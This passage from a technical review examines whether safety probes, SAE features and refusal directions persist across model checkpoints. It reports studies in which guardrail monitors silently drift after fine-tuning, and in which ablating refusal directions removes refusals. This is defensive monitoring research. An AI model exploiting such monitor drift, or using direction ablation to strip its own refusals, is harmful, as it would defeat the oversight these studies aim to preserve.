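| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 |

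No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed random, so the passes were not due to chance. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, which supports the usual threshold as a minimum. But exceeding it isn't sufficient, since 41% of the pairs above it in DINOv2's layer 6 failed.

Li's formula for the same error measured at the edited layer, before any later layers run, explains why:

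error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two features' firing strengths across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall firing strengths. If two features fire equally strongly overall (r = 1), with c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9, the error is 0.29 and the pair fails, although most researchers would accept a decoder cosine of 0.95 as a match. This measure takes less computation than the full test and wrongly predicted its outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines.

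Only the SAE changed in Li's test, so both ablations ran through the same later layers. Between two checkpoints, the later layers differ too, so a failed match could come from the SAE's seed or from the model update. Running the test first on two SAEs trained on the parent checkpoint with different seeds would show how many matches fail because of the seed alone.

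## Testing whether a frozen probe still works

An operator who already runs a monitor can test it directly instead of matching directions and features. Many monitors are probes because probes reuse activations that the model computes anyway. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, using a probe as the first stage of a monitoring system cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Geometry gives only indirect evidence about a probe's accuracy on the next checkpoint. Shire and Kim, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite a study by Tsatsos in which the angle between two models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked.

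### Frozen and refit probes

To test a frozen probe, the operator runs the same held-out, labeled prompts through both checkpoints and computes

ΔAUC = AUC on the child's activations − AUC on the parent's activations

With 150 prompts per class, an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.013. The standard error of the difference between the parent and child AUCs is usually smaller, because a prompt that is hard to classify in the parent tends to be hard in the child too.

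If the AUC falls, a refit probe shows whether the signal was lost or only moved. Suppose the AUC is 0.95 on the parent and the frozen probe scores 0.80 on the child. If a refit probe reaches 0.94, the signal has moved. If it reaches only 0.81, a linear probe can no longer find the signal at that layer and token position. The recovery fraction puts this on one scale:

recovery = (AUC_refit − AUC_frozen) / (AUC_parent − AUC_frozen)

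The fraction is 0.93 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. The refit probe needs the same layer, token position and number of labels as the original, or the fraction will partly measure those differences.

Refit probes can also improve from one checkpoint to the next. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tracked them through the training of OLMo 3 7B. With a million labels, their error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training further lowered the error of probes for truth, whatever the number of labels. A frozen probe can therefore keep the AUC it had on the parent and still do worse than a new probe would. Comparing the frozen probe's AUC with its AUC on the parent shows whether it has deteriorated, and comparing it with the refit probe's AUC shows what the operator would gain by retraining.

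An AUC above 0.5 on the child is weak evidence that anything persisted. Bakker and Louizos (2026, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*) moved probes directly between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same dimensions but were trained independently. The transferred probes performed at chance on trivia questions. When the models judged the safety of their own answers, the AUC averaged 0.64, with averages for individual settings ranging from 0.48 to 0.79. If two classes differ strongly, an unrelated weight vector can pick up part of the difference, and whether this pushes the AUC above or below 0.5 is random. Scoring the child's activations with random weight vectors matched to the activations' covariance would show how high an AUC an unrelated vector can reach.

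### Duan's benchmark

Duan ran the frozen-probe test on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, with four monitors:

- Harmfulness: harmful against harmless prompts.
- Privacy: text with personal information against text without it.
- High stakes: matched synthetic prompts on the same topics, with high or low stakes.
- Refusal-compliance: unsafe prompts against safe ones that resemble them.

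Each probe read the residual stream at the last prompt token in one of six layers. Duan trained five probes per layer on different subsamples of the training data.

Five of the twelve updates were methods of quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, on general instructions, safe refusals and the removal of personal information, and three more were the same fine-tunes merged permanently into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantised model, and it used the safety data. Because three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations, or "cells".

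Duan set the failure criteria before the full run. A cell counted only if the probe's AUC on the original model was at least 0.75. A fall of at least 0.05 was a "big drop", and a final AUC below 0.70 was an "operational failure".

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 1.9% | 0% |
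| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Duan explains the split by the fact that quantisation methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. LoRA and merged LoRA gave nearly identical results, which shows that the damage came from the change in weights and not from how the operator serves them.

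The 1,680 fine-tuning cells make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they all come from eight fine-tunes, four per model. Cells that differ only in layer or subsample share the same fine-tuned model, and the merged cells repeat the LoRA cells almost exactly. Other training data could therefore give quite different percentages. In a check with three random seeds for the safety fine-tune, the median changes differed by at most 0.024. The higher rate for QLoRA is hard to interpret because it comes from the safety data alone, while the LoRA rate pools three datasets.

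Big drops occurred in 57.1% of cells for the privacy monitor, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. Part of this spread comes from the criterion. If the scores in both classes are normal with equal spread, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where d′ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The refusal-compliance monitor started at a median AUC of 0.993, so losing 20% of d′ would cost it about 0.02. The privacy monitor started at 0.848, and the same proportional loss would cost it about 0.05, which is a big drop. But the privacy monitor did lose more. Converted to d′, the median changes come to about 31% for privacy and 8% for refusal-compliance.

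The refusal-compliance monitor remained stable even though some of the fine-tunes trained refusal directly. Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for it. However, this monitor classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and doesn't predict whether the model will refuse them, so we can't tell from this result whether a monitor of refusal itself would have survived.

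Across 42 cells, refit probes had a median recovery fraction of 0.981. The median doesn't rule out poor recovery in some cells, so an operator would still need to check each monitor.

Duan also trained models to predict the fall in AUC from facts available before the update, such as the monitor's layer and original accuracy. For types of update absent from the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured changes, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. For a monitored model absent from the training data, the predictions were barely better than the table's. An operator can use such predictions to decide which monitors to recheck first, but not as a substitute for rechecking them.

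### Realigning the activations

If the signal has only moved, the operator may be able to move it back without collecting new labels. Duan ran unlabeled prompts through both checkpoints and fitted a map A from the child's activations to the parent's. The frozen probe then scored A·x instead of the child's activation x. This requires the operator to have kept the parent checkpoint, or at least its activations on those prompts.

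Duan tested the repair on 216 cells, 111 of which had deteriorated enough to need it. All 111 either recovered at least half the lost AUC or returned to an AUC above 0.70. This success criterion is lenient, but the typical repair did much better. The privacy monitors had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so an arbitrary map could not have produced these results.

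A probe can fail even when the activations are well aligned. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* reports that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer when probes are moved between different models using unlabeled text. An operator should therefore test a realigned probe on labeled safety prompts, even though fitting the map requires no labels.

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by its angles to them. If g(x) is the vector formed by joining the activations from all layers, the i-th coordinate is

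r_i(x) = arccos[ g(x) · g(a_i) / (|g(x)| |g(a_i)|) ]

where a_i is the i-th anchor. The number of coordinates depends only on the number of anchors, so a probe trained on them also fits a model of a different size. On a single model, these anchored probes performed nearly as well as ordinary ones for safety monitoring.

Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's set-up and fine-tuned two Qwen models on 256 or 512 refusal examples. Ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 AUC, averaged over six layers. Anchored probes that joined the same six layers lost 0.001 to 0.042. Most of the benefit seems to come from joining the layers, since single-layer anchored probes lost 0.040 to 0.130.

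These probes kept the anchors' activations from the original model, but the anchors can also be run through the updated model. If the update had rotated all the activations together, this would have cancelled the rotation exactly, because rotations preserve angles. For the single-layer probes on the 7B model, it roughly halved the losses, so some of the movement was shared. For the probes that joined layers, it didn't help consistently and sometimes made the losses worse.

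Anchored probes also transferred between independently trained models, keeping at least 85% of their AUC above chance on average in each kind of task. But they failed in some cases where a refit probe worked. For example, probes that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS 20B, while probes trained on that model scored about 0.79.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

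Duan's criteria all use AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold at which a deployed monitor raises an alarm. Suppose four harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, four harmful ones score 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the monitor flags any score of at least 5. It makes no mistakes, and its AUC is 1. If an update adds 2 to every score, the harmless prompts score 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the monitor now flags two of them. If the update instead subtracts 2, one harmful prompt scores 4 and the monitor misses it. The AUC is still 1 in both cases, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order.

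Shire and Kim measured how often this happens with public models. They trained probes on 4,000 prompts, averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied each probe, with the same threshold, to a later checkpoint. Their 18 main comparisons come from 16 updates. Nine start from base models, and most of those end at the model's chat version. The other nine cover releases of chat models and individual steps of post-training.

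| Update | False-alarm rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to Instruct | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | × 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

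In the first row, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. (The ratio in the table is an average over many data splits, so it is not exactly the ratio of those two figures.) That update also caused the largest change in AUC among the 18 comparisons, only 0.0058. All 18 would have passed Duan's criteria. Yet the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another, where the monitor missed many more harmful prompts.

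A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate is sensitive to chance. With 1,000 harmless prompts, it lies near the tenth-highest score, so the true false-alarm rate varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, even if the model never changes. To account for this, Shire and Kim re-divided the harmless prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results. In four of the ten comparisons where the false-alarm rate doubled, the range across these divisions included ratios below two. The largest changes were far outside this range. They also ran one unchanged model on two types of GPU, and the ratio of false-alarm rates stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at every layer.

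Comparing whole representations didn't reveal the problem either. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, even though false alarms roughly tripled.

### Explaining the change and resetting the threshold

A shift in the harmless scores and a change in their spread account for most of this. If the scores are normal, a 1% threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would put 15% of harmless prompts above it. Leaving the mean alone and widening the spread by half would put 6% above it. Shire and Kim's two-moment model applies both changes to each old score s:

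s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, with subscript 0 for before the update and 1 for after it. The model then counts how many adjusted scores exceed the threshold.

Shire and Kim registered their predictions for 63 cells, covering several layers of the nine later updates, before they computed any evaluation scores. The modelled change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of cells, compared with 73% for a model that allowed only a shift. Many cells hardly changed and so were easy to predict. Among the 22 that did change, the figures were 77% and 41%. The model uses the mean and spread measured after the update, so it can explain the change but can't forecast it.

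An operator can detect the problem by rescoring stored harmless prompts with the new checkpoint and counting the false alarms. In 156 cells from the base-model updates, this method identified 94% of the cells where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria identified only 2% of the cells where the rate had doubled or halved.

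The operator can repair the monitor with the same stored prompts by moving the threshold to the score that 1% of them now exceed. With 1,000 prompts, this returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons that started from base models. The reset needs no new labels and leaves the probe unchanged, but it does not necessarily restore detection. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the monitor flagged 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

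The stored prompts must resemble the harmless prompts that the monitor receives in use. Shire and Kim describe *The base case*, an anonymous submission from October 2026 that tested a similar reset on OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. The reset restored the false-alarm rate only when the prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. These checks also assume that the drift is not adversarial, since an attacker who can alter the stored prompts or control the update can defeat them.

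Recentring the activations on recent traffic is riskier. Shire and Kim's probes subtract the average activation of a training set that is half harmful. Traffic is mostly harmless, so subtracting its average instead makes the probe's harm scores for ordinary prompts too high. When Shire and Kim tried this with traffic that was 1% harmful, false alarms reached about 5 to 24 times the target.

Realignment repaired the probe in all of Duan's cells, but it does not reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried it on their two sets of nine comparisons and on nine fine-tunes of their own. AUC was high both before and after realignment. The false-alarm rate ended more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases with ridge regression, and in 13 with Procrustes maps, which can't shrink the activations. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore measure its false-alarm rate afterwards,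 and probably reset the threshold.

### Which updates move a probe most

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to degrade frozen probes more than the later stages of post-training do. Shire and Kim describe another anonymous submission from October 2026, *Fighting the drift*, which tested frozen probes across the SFT, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refit probes appeared at the SFT stage. Realignment closed much of the gap, but sometimes the frozen probe's performance levelled off below the refit probe's or got worse. In Shire and Kim's own data, false alarms rose 5.9-fold when OLMo 2 went from base model to SFT, and changed by about 6% or less at each of the next two steps. The prompt format also changed at the SFT step, so the change in weights may not explain the whole rise.

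The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for the same number of steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions that served as a placebo update. The false-alarm rate's average error, measured on a log scale, was more than five times as large after the safety data as after Alpaca. Each version came from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The damage was greatest after only 25 training steps.

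It is less clear why Duan found larger falls in AUC after LoRA (median 0.037) than Shire and Kim found after fine-tuning (median about 0.009). The models, datasets and training all differed. Another plausible reason is that Duan's probes read only the last token, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many. Laubrock found that token position mattered in probes for whether a person or an AI had written a text. At positions within the text, moving a probe between the base and post-trained versions of a model lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average. At the last position, the probes transferred only partially, and hardly at all for one Gemma model on newspaper texts. When Shire and Kim repeated their analysis at the last position, the AUC for OLMo 2's SFT step fell by 0.048, just short of Duan's criterion for a big drop.

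Some probes keep working through long stretches of pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict from a checkpoint's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. A network trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B had an AUC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one tested. These similar scores are weaker evidence of a persistent internal signal than they appear, because a probe that only recognises hard questions would transfer well if the same questions stay hard.

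Liu and colleagues also damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. Its actual success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the rate predicted by the probe fell only from 52% to 46%. The noise reduced the AUC of a probe trained on the undamaged checkpoint only from 0.79 to 0.76.

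## Testing whether the same intervention has the same effect

When Liu and colleagues added noise to the weights, it harmed the model's answers far more than it changed the probe's prediction of them. A probe can detect information in the activations that the later layers don't use. An intervention tests whether they use it. If ablating a direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and ablating an unrelated direction doesn't, then refusal in that checkpoint depends on the first direction. By the causal standard, the mechanism persists if the same change to the activations has the same effect on behaviour in both checkpoints. High cosines, matched features and working probes are reasons to expect the same effect, but the intervention is still needed to confirm it.

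Interventions can also give misleading results. A large steering vector can push activations into a range that no prompt would produce, triggering refusal through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. An ablation can leave behaviour unchanged because another component compensates. A causal comparison therefore needs several controls.

### The two-by-two design

The researcher uses the same method to extract one direction from the parent and one from the child, then tests each direction on both checkpoints, giving four combinations. In the ablation version, she removes the direction and counts refusals of harmful requests not used in the extraction. In the steering version, she adds the direction and counts refusals of harmless requests. She uses ablation here only to measure how much a checkpoint's refusal depends on the direction, based on how far refusals fall.

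For steering, the simplest control is a random vector of the same length. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used this control to test a vector equal to the mean activation of a Llama SFT checkpoint minus that of its base model. The researchers added the vector to the base model and measured how often it followed a cue in the prompt. The rate was 0.87 with the vector, 0.18 with a random vector of the same expected length, and 0.18 with no vector. They drew only one random vector, so the result doesn't show how much the control varies between draws.

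Random vectors are a poor control for ablation. Ablating a random direction from a 4,096-dimensional activation removes on average 1/4,096 of its squared length, which would hardly affect any model. A direction that separates text about two topics unrelated to refusal, such as cooking and sport, is a better control, provided that ablating it removes about as much of the activation as ablating the refusal direction does.

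Steering also requires a choice of dose. A transformer layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, so the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation. If the child's activations are twice as long as the parent's, the same vector is about half as strong in the child. The researcher can correct for this by adding

α · s · r̂

where r̂ is the direction, s is the typical length of that checkpoint's activations at the layer, and α is the same in all four cells. She could instead choose the best α separately for each cell, but that tests whether the direction can work at some dose, and a direction that needs three times the dose in the child has not kept the same effect. Either way, the prompts that determine the dose should be different from those that determine the score. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), for example, chose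 among five strengths on 200 instructions and scored the result on 800 others.

The last control is a test of unrelated abilities. If an ablation makes the model write gibberish, an automatic judge may count the lack of a refusal as a success. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tripling the dose never increased the effect of the SFT vector, but it lowered the model's accuracy at every layer tested.

### The transfer ratio

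The four cells allow a simple summary:

transfer ratio = effect of the parent's direction in the child / effect of the child's own direction in the child

Each effect is the change in refusal relative to the control direction. The refusal rates below are invented, and assume 200 harmful prompts:

| Ablated direction (invented data) | Refusal in parent | Refusal in child |
|---|---|---|
| Control direction | 95% | 89% |
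| Parent's refusal direction | 12% | 34% |
| Child's refusal direction | 20% | 20% |

In the child, the parent's direction lowers refusal by 55 percentage points and the child's own lowers it by 69, a ratio of 0.80. The reverse ratio, for the child's direction in the parent, is 75/83, or 0.90. If we treat the three rates in the child as independent, the standard error of the first ratio is about 0.06. The parent's direction has therefore kept most of its effect, but probably not all. To see how much of the shortfall comes from estimation noise, the researcher can extract a second direction from the child with fresh prompts and compute the same ratio for it.

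The cosine c between the parent's and child's refusal directions gives a rough prediction for the ratio. Suppose that refusal in the child depends only on s, the component along the child's own direction. Ablating the parent's direction leaves s(1 − c²), so it removes a share c² of s. Steering with the parent's direction changes s by c times as much as steering with the child's own direction at the same strength. With a cosine of 0.72, ablation therefore removes 52% of s, and steering changes s by 72% as much. Refusal rates need not change in proportion to s, but a ratio near zero at a cosine of 0.95 would be hard to explain by rotation alone.

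The ratio becomes unstable when the child's own direction has little effect. Suppose another child refuses 15% of the prompts under the control ablation, 11% without the parent's direction and 10% without its own. The ratio is 4/5, again 0.80, but its standard error is now about 0.57. Even the sign of the denominator is uncertain, because the five-point difference has a standard error of more than three points. Testing every condition on the same prompts reduces the error somewhat. It is still sensible to set a minimum for the child's own effect in advance, and to report only the differences in percentage points when the effect falls below it.

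*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports that when steering vectors were moved between prompt types and datasets, their effect depended mainly on the prompt type or dataset they were applied to, and much less on the one they were trained on. For example, vectors from any of the datasets worked on one set of science questions. The paper notes that weak transfer may mean only that there was little effect to transfer.

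*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports transfer ratios for vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. A ratio of 1 means the transferred vectors helped the recipient model as much as its own vectors did, and 0 means they didn't help. When the recipients were base models, vectors from their instruction-tuned or mathematical relatives had ratios between 0.28 and 0.74. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions. That conclusion is too strong for the ratio of 0.28, where more than two thirds of the benefit was lost.

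### What the four cells can show

A ratio uses only two of the four cells, and the full pattern is more informative:

| Parent's direction in parent | Child's direction in parent | Parent's direction in child | Child's direction in child | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | Large | Both checkpoints use much the same direction |
| Large | Small | Small | Large | Each has a working direction, but they are not interchangeable |
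| Small | Small | Large | Large | The child uses a direction that the parent contained but did not use this way |
| Large | Large | Small | Small | The child still contains the direction, but its behaviour depends on it much less |
| Large | Small | Large | Small | The extraction failed in the child, and the old direction still works |
| Large | Small | Small | Small | Neither direction controls the behaviour in the child |

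The third row describes a real case from *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The study compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. Both models processed the same reasoning texts, and the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector for each model, using tokens shortly before the text changed course. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Either vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, to a similar degree, but neither had this effect in the base model.

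The four cells support the claim that the base model contained the direction and fine-tuning made the later layers respond to it. Comparing only the vectors could have led to the broader conclusion that backtracking was already present in the base model. The ratio would have been useless with the base model as the recipient, because it would have divided one negligible effect by another.

Ward and colleagues ran unusually thorough controls, also steering with the average activation, random noise, a scaled copy of the activation itself, and vectors for two other kinds of reasoning step. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. Noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, so comparing only against no steering would have exaggerated the effect. However, the main score counts the words "wait" and "hmm", so it could miss cases where a base model changes course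 without writing them. The direction can trigger backtracking, but it was also active in many places where the model did not backtrack, so it is at most part of the usual cause.

Cosines can also be misleading in the other direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors* found a vector that worked on other datasets even though it didn't align with their vectors. In another model, the vectors for different datasets were moderately aligned, but steering had no overall effect.

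### Refusal in the OLMo checkpoints

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, from August 2026, tracked refusal across five released checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model: the base model, SFT, DPO, a reinforcement-learning checkpoint and the final Instruct model. The study extracted a direction from each checkpoint using 60 harmful prompts, ablated that direction in the same checkpoint, and had another model judge the answers.

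The base model rarely refused, and ablation made almost no difference. The other four checkpoints refused nearly every prompt before ablation. Although their directions were closely aligned, ablation removed substantially fewer refusals at the SFT checkpoint than at the three later ones. The mechanism was in place from SFT onward by the same-direction standard, but the causal test indicates that refusal came to depend on it more heavily after that stage.

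These results cover only the two cells in which a checkpoint receives its own direction. The two directions are nearly parallel, so the SFT direction would probably work about as well in the DPO checkpoint as the DPO direction does. That would mean the change is in how the rest of the model uses the direction. Running the other two cells would test this.

The researcher proposes that refusal is easier to ablate when training examples all begin with the same few words, because the resulting changes in activations are concentrated in fewer dimensions. In a separate experiment, the researcher trained the model to refuse chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different opening words. At similar refusal rates, ablation had less effect after training on more varied openings. But this does not obviously explain the difference between SFT and DPO, because the measured concentration was similar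 in both.

The paper calls its comparison between stages descriptive because the stages differ in data, objective and length of training. Each direction was also tested on the same prompts used to extract it, which favours a large effect. The SFT result therefore does not show that refusal in general became stronger or weaker, and the negative result for the base model does not rule out a mechanism that this extraction method misses.

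### Length, angle and effect after sequential fine-tuning

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured the geometry and the causal effect separately. They fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety prompts. They trained the model on these prompts either with supplied answers, which were refusals for the harmful prompts, or with distillation, which trained it to match the original model's output probabilities.

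At each stage they extracted a new difference of means and recorded its length and its cosine with the original. They then ablated the checkpoint's own direction on 60 harmful prompts that they had not used for extraction, and computed

share of refusals removed = 1 − (refusal rate after ablation / refusal rate before)

The table gives averages over three task orders. Harmful compliance comes from a separate benchmark of 240 requests, without any ablation.

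| Checkpoint | Cosine with original | Length | Refusal rate | Share removed by ablation | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 2.89 | 72% | 42% | 52.1% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 2.08 | 15% | −29% | 69.6% |
| Mistral, with safety answers | 0.718 | 2.44 | 99% | 19% | 1.0% |
| Mistral, with distillation | 0.976 | 2.92 | 70% | 32% | 46.7% |
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 2.77 | 97% | 69% | 5.8% |
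| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 2.43 | 64% | 65% | 38.3% |
| Llama, with safety answers | 0.827 | 2.51 | 100% | 6% | 1.2% |
| Llama, with distillation | 0.995 | 2.79 | 98% | 71% | 4.9% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone rotated the direction by nearly the same amount as training with safety answers, but harmful compliance was 69.6% after the former and 1.0% after the latter. The angle can therefore be used to detect a change, but not to determine whether the model became safer.

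In the Llama results, changes in the causal effect of ablation did not match changes in how often the model refused. After training on the tasks alone, the model was much more willing to help with harmful requests, but ablation still removed about two thirds of the remaining refusals. When the training data also included safety answers, the model refused everything, but ablation removed only 6% of refusals. That figure was consistently low across three random seeds for one task order.

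Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only one direction and one layer, and they point out that refusal may have moved to another. The old direction may also still contribute, but the model now favours refusal so strongly that removing it rarely changes the answer. Once the refusal rate reaches 100%, it can't measure any further increase in that preference. Comparing the probability of a refusal with that of a compliant answer, before and after ablation, would help distinguish these explanations.

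Mistral's −29% shows the problem with small denominators. A refusal rate of 15% is nine of the 60 prompts, so about three extra refusals after ablation would produce that figure. Over three seeds for one task order, the average was −26%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points.

The vectors' lengths matter for steering. If the researchers had added each Mistral checkpoint's difference of means without rescaling it, the original vector would have been 39% longer than the one from the tasks-only checkpoint, and any difference in their effects could have come from length rather than direction.

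### Patching activations across checkpoints

Unlike directional ablation, cross-checkpoint patching doesn't require finding a direction first. The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same input, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) did this one layer at a time with base and preference-tuned models. It measured the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a rejected one, which can reveal changes too small to alter the written answer.

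Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, put such a score on a common scale:

restoration = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_tuned − F_base)

Here F measures the behaviour or an associated internal signal. A score of 1 means that transferring one activation accounts for the whole difference between the base and tuned models. Like the transfer ratio, this score is unreliable when its denominator is small.

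A component with a high score may not be where training made the change, because it might only collect signals from earlier components whose weights changed. Sun and colleagues therefore also copied a component's weights, without its activations, from the tuned model to the base model. In their study of instruction following, the weights that restored the signal were mostly in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers collected the signal and passed it on.

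Copying only part of an activation can test a specific explanation of what changed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model, but only within a plane that represents periodic features of the task. Accuracy rose slightly, from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying them along 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered about 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The second result is less surprising, since the researchers chose those directions to capture the difference.

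A foreign activation can also disrupt the model that receives it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the parent's internal response to a harmful request makes the child refuse. She runs the parent on a harmful request x′, and copies an activation into the child's run on a similar harmless request x. As a control, she copies the parent's activation for the *same* harmless request x into the child. The effect of the harmful content is then

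refusal with the parent's activation for x′ − refusal with the parent's activation for x

In a hypothetical example, the child refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 70% with the harmful activation and 25% with the harmless one. Of the 68 added percentage points, 45 come from the activation's content and 23 from mixing two checkpoints.

Such disruption can be large. Laubrock moved activations between base models and their SFT versions, and found that the resulting hybrids can produce effects found in neither model. In one pair, activations from the SFT model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the SFT model scored only −0.04. A researcher who looked only at the direction of the change would have counted this as successful transfer.

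*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two further controls that would suit a comparison of checkpoints. One takes the activation from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, to test whether the effect depends on the particular tokens. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen attention heads from outside the proposed circuit.

Researchers also need to check that patching works within a single checkpoint. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could decode carry digits during addition but could not reliably control the answer by patching them. In such a case, a failed transfer between checkpoints would not be evidence for or against persistence.

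### What patching one component at a time can miss

Even a clean patching result may not predict what happens when two components change together. Imagine two attention heads in the same layer, so that neither feeds the other. The refusal rates are again invented:

| Heads ablated | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 95% |
| Head 1 | 85% | 85% |
| Head 2 | 85% | 85% |
| Both | 75% | 25% |

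Every test of a single head gives the same result in both checkpoints. The checkpoints differ only in the last row, where both heads are removed. The two effects add in the parent, but in the child each head largely compensates for the loss of the other.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyses this problem for components in different layers. If head A feeds head B, patching A alone lets B recompute its output, and patching B alone leaves A at its normal value. Neither experiment changes A while holding B fixed, or sets both at once. These experiments therefore cannot detect any interaction that is zero in the states they reach, however many measurements the researcher takes.

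They measure the interaction with four runs. Let Y(u, v) be the output score when A has the replacement value u and B has the replacement value v, and let 0 stand for a component's normal value:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If T is zero, the effect of B is the same whether or not A has changed. In the invented example, T is 0 for the parent and −50 percentage points for the child.

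The amount that patching one component at a time can miss depends on the connection and on which mechanisms the researcher considers. Kadu and colleagues prove that for straight-line connections and cubic mechanisms, it misses 30% of the possible dimensions with two components and 71.4% with five. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-component tests never missed a cubic interaction completely. But in 171 of those runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both components changed.

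They then measured T in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the right person's name. Changing an upstream head altered the effect of a later head by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Single states could deviate more, by up to 17.4% in a typical run. A replication on 24 new prompts stayed within both size limits the researchers had set in advance. They still call the result exploratory, because effects in the comparison heads were mostly too close to numerical noise to measure.

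That result is reassuring about one pair of head types in one small model, with the later head's output held fixed. It does not show that effects add in a refusal circuit. Further training can also change an upstream component, and an effect measured in the parent may then no longer hold. An auditor who wants to reuse the effect of a single head should run the two missing conditions in both checkpoints.

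### Stitching two checkpoints together

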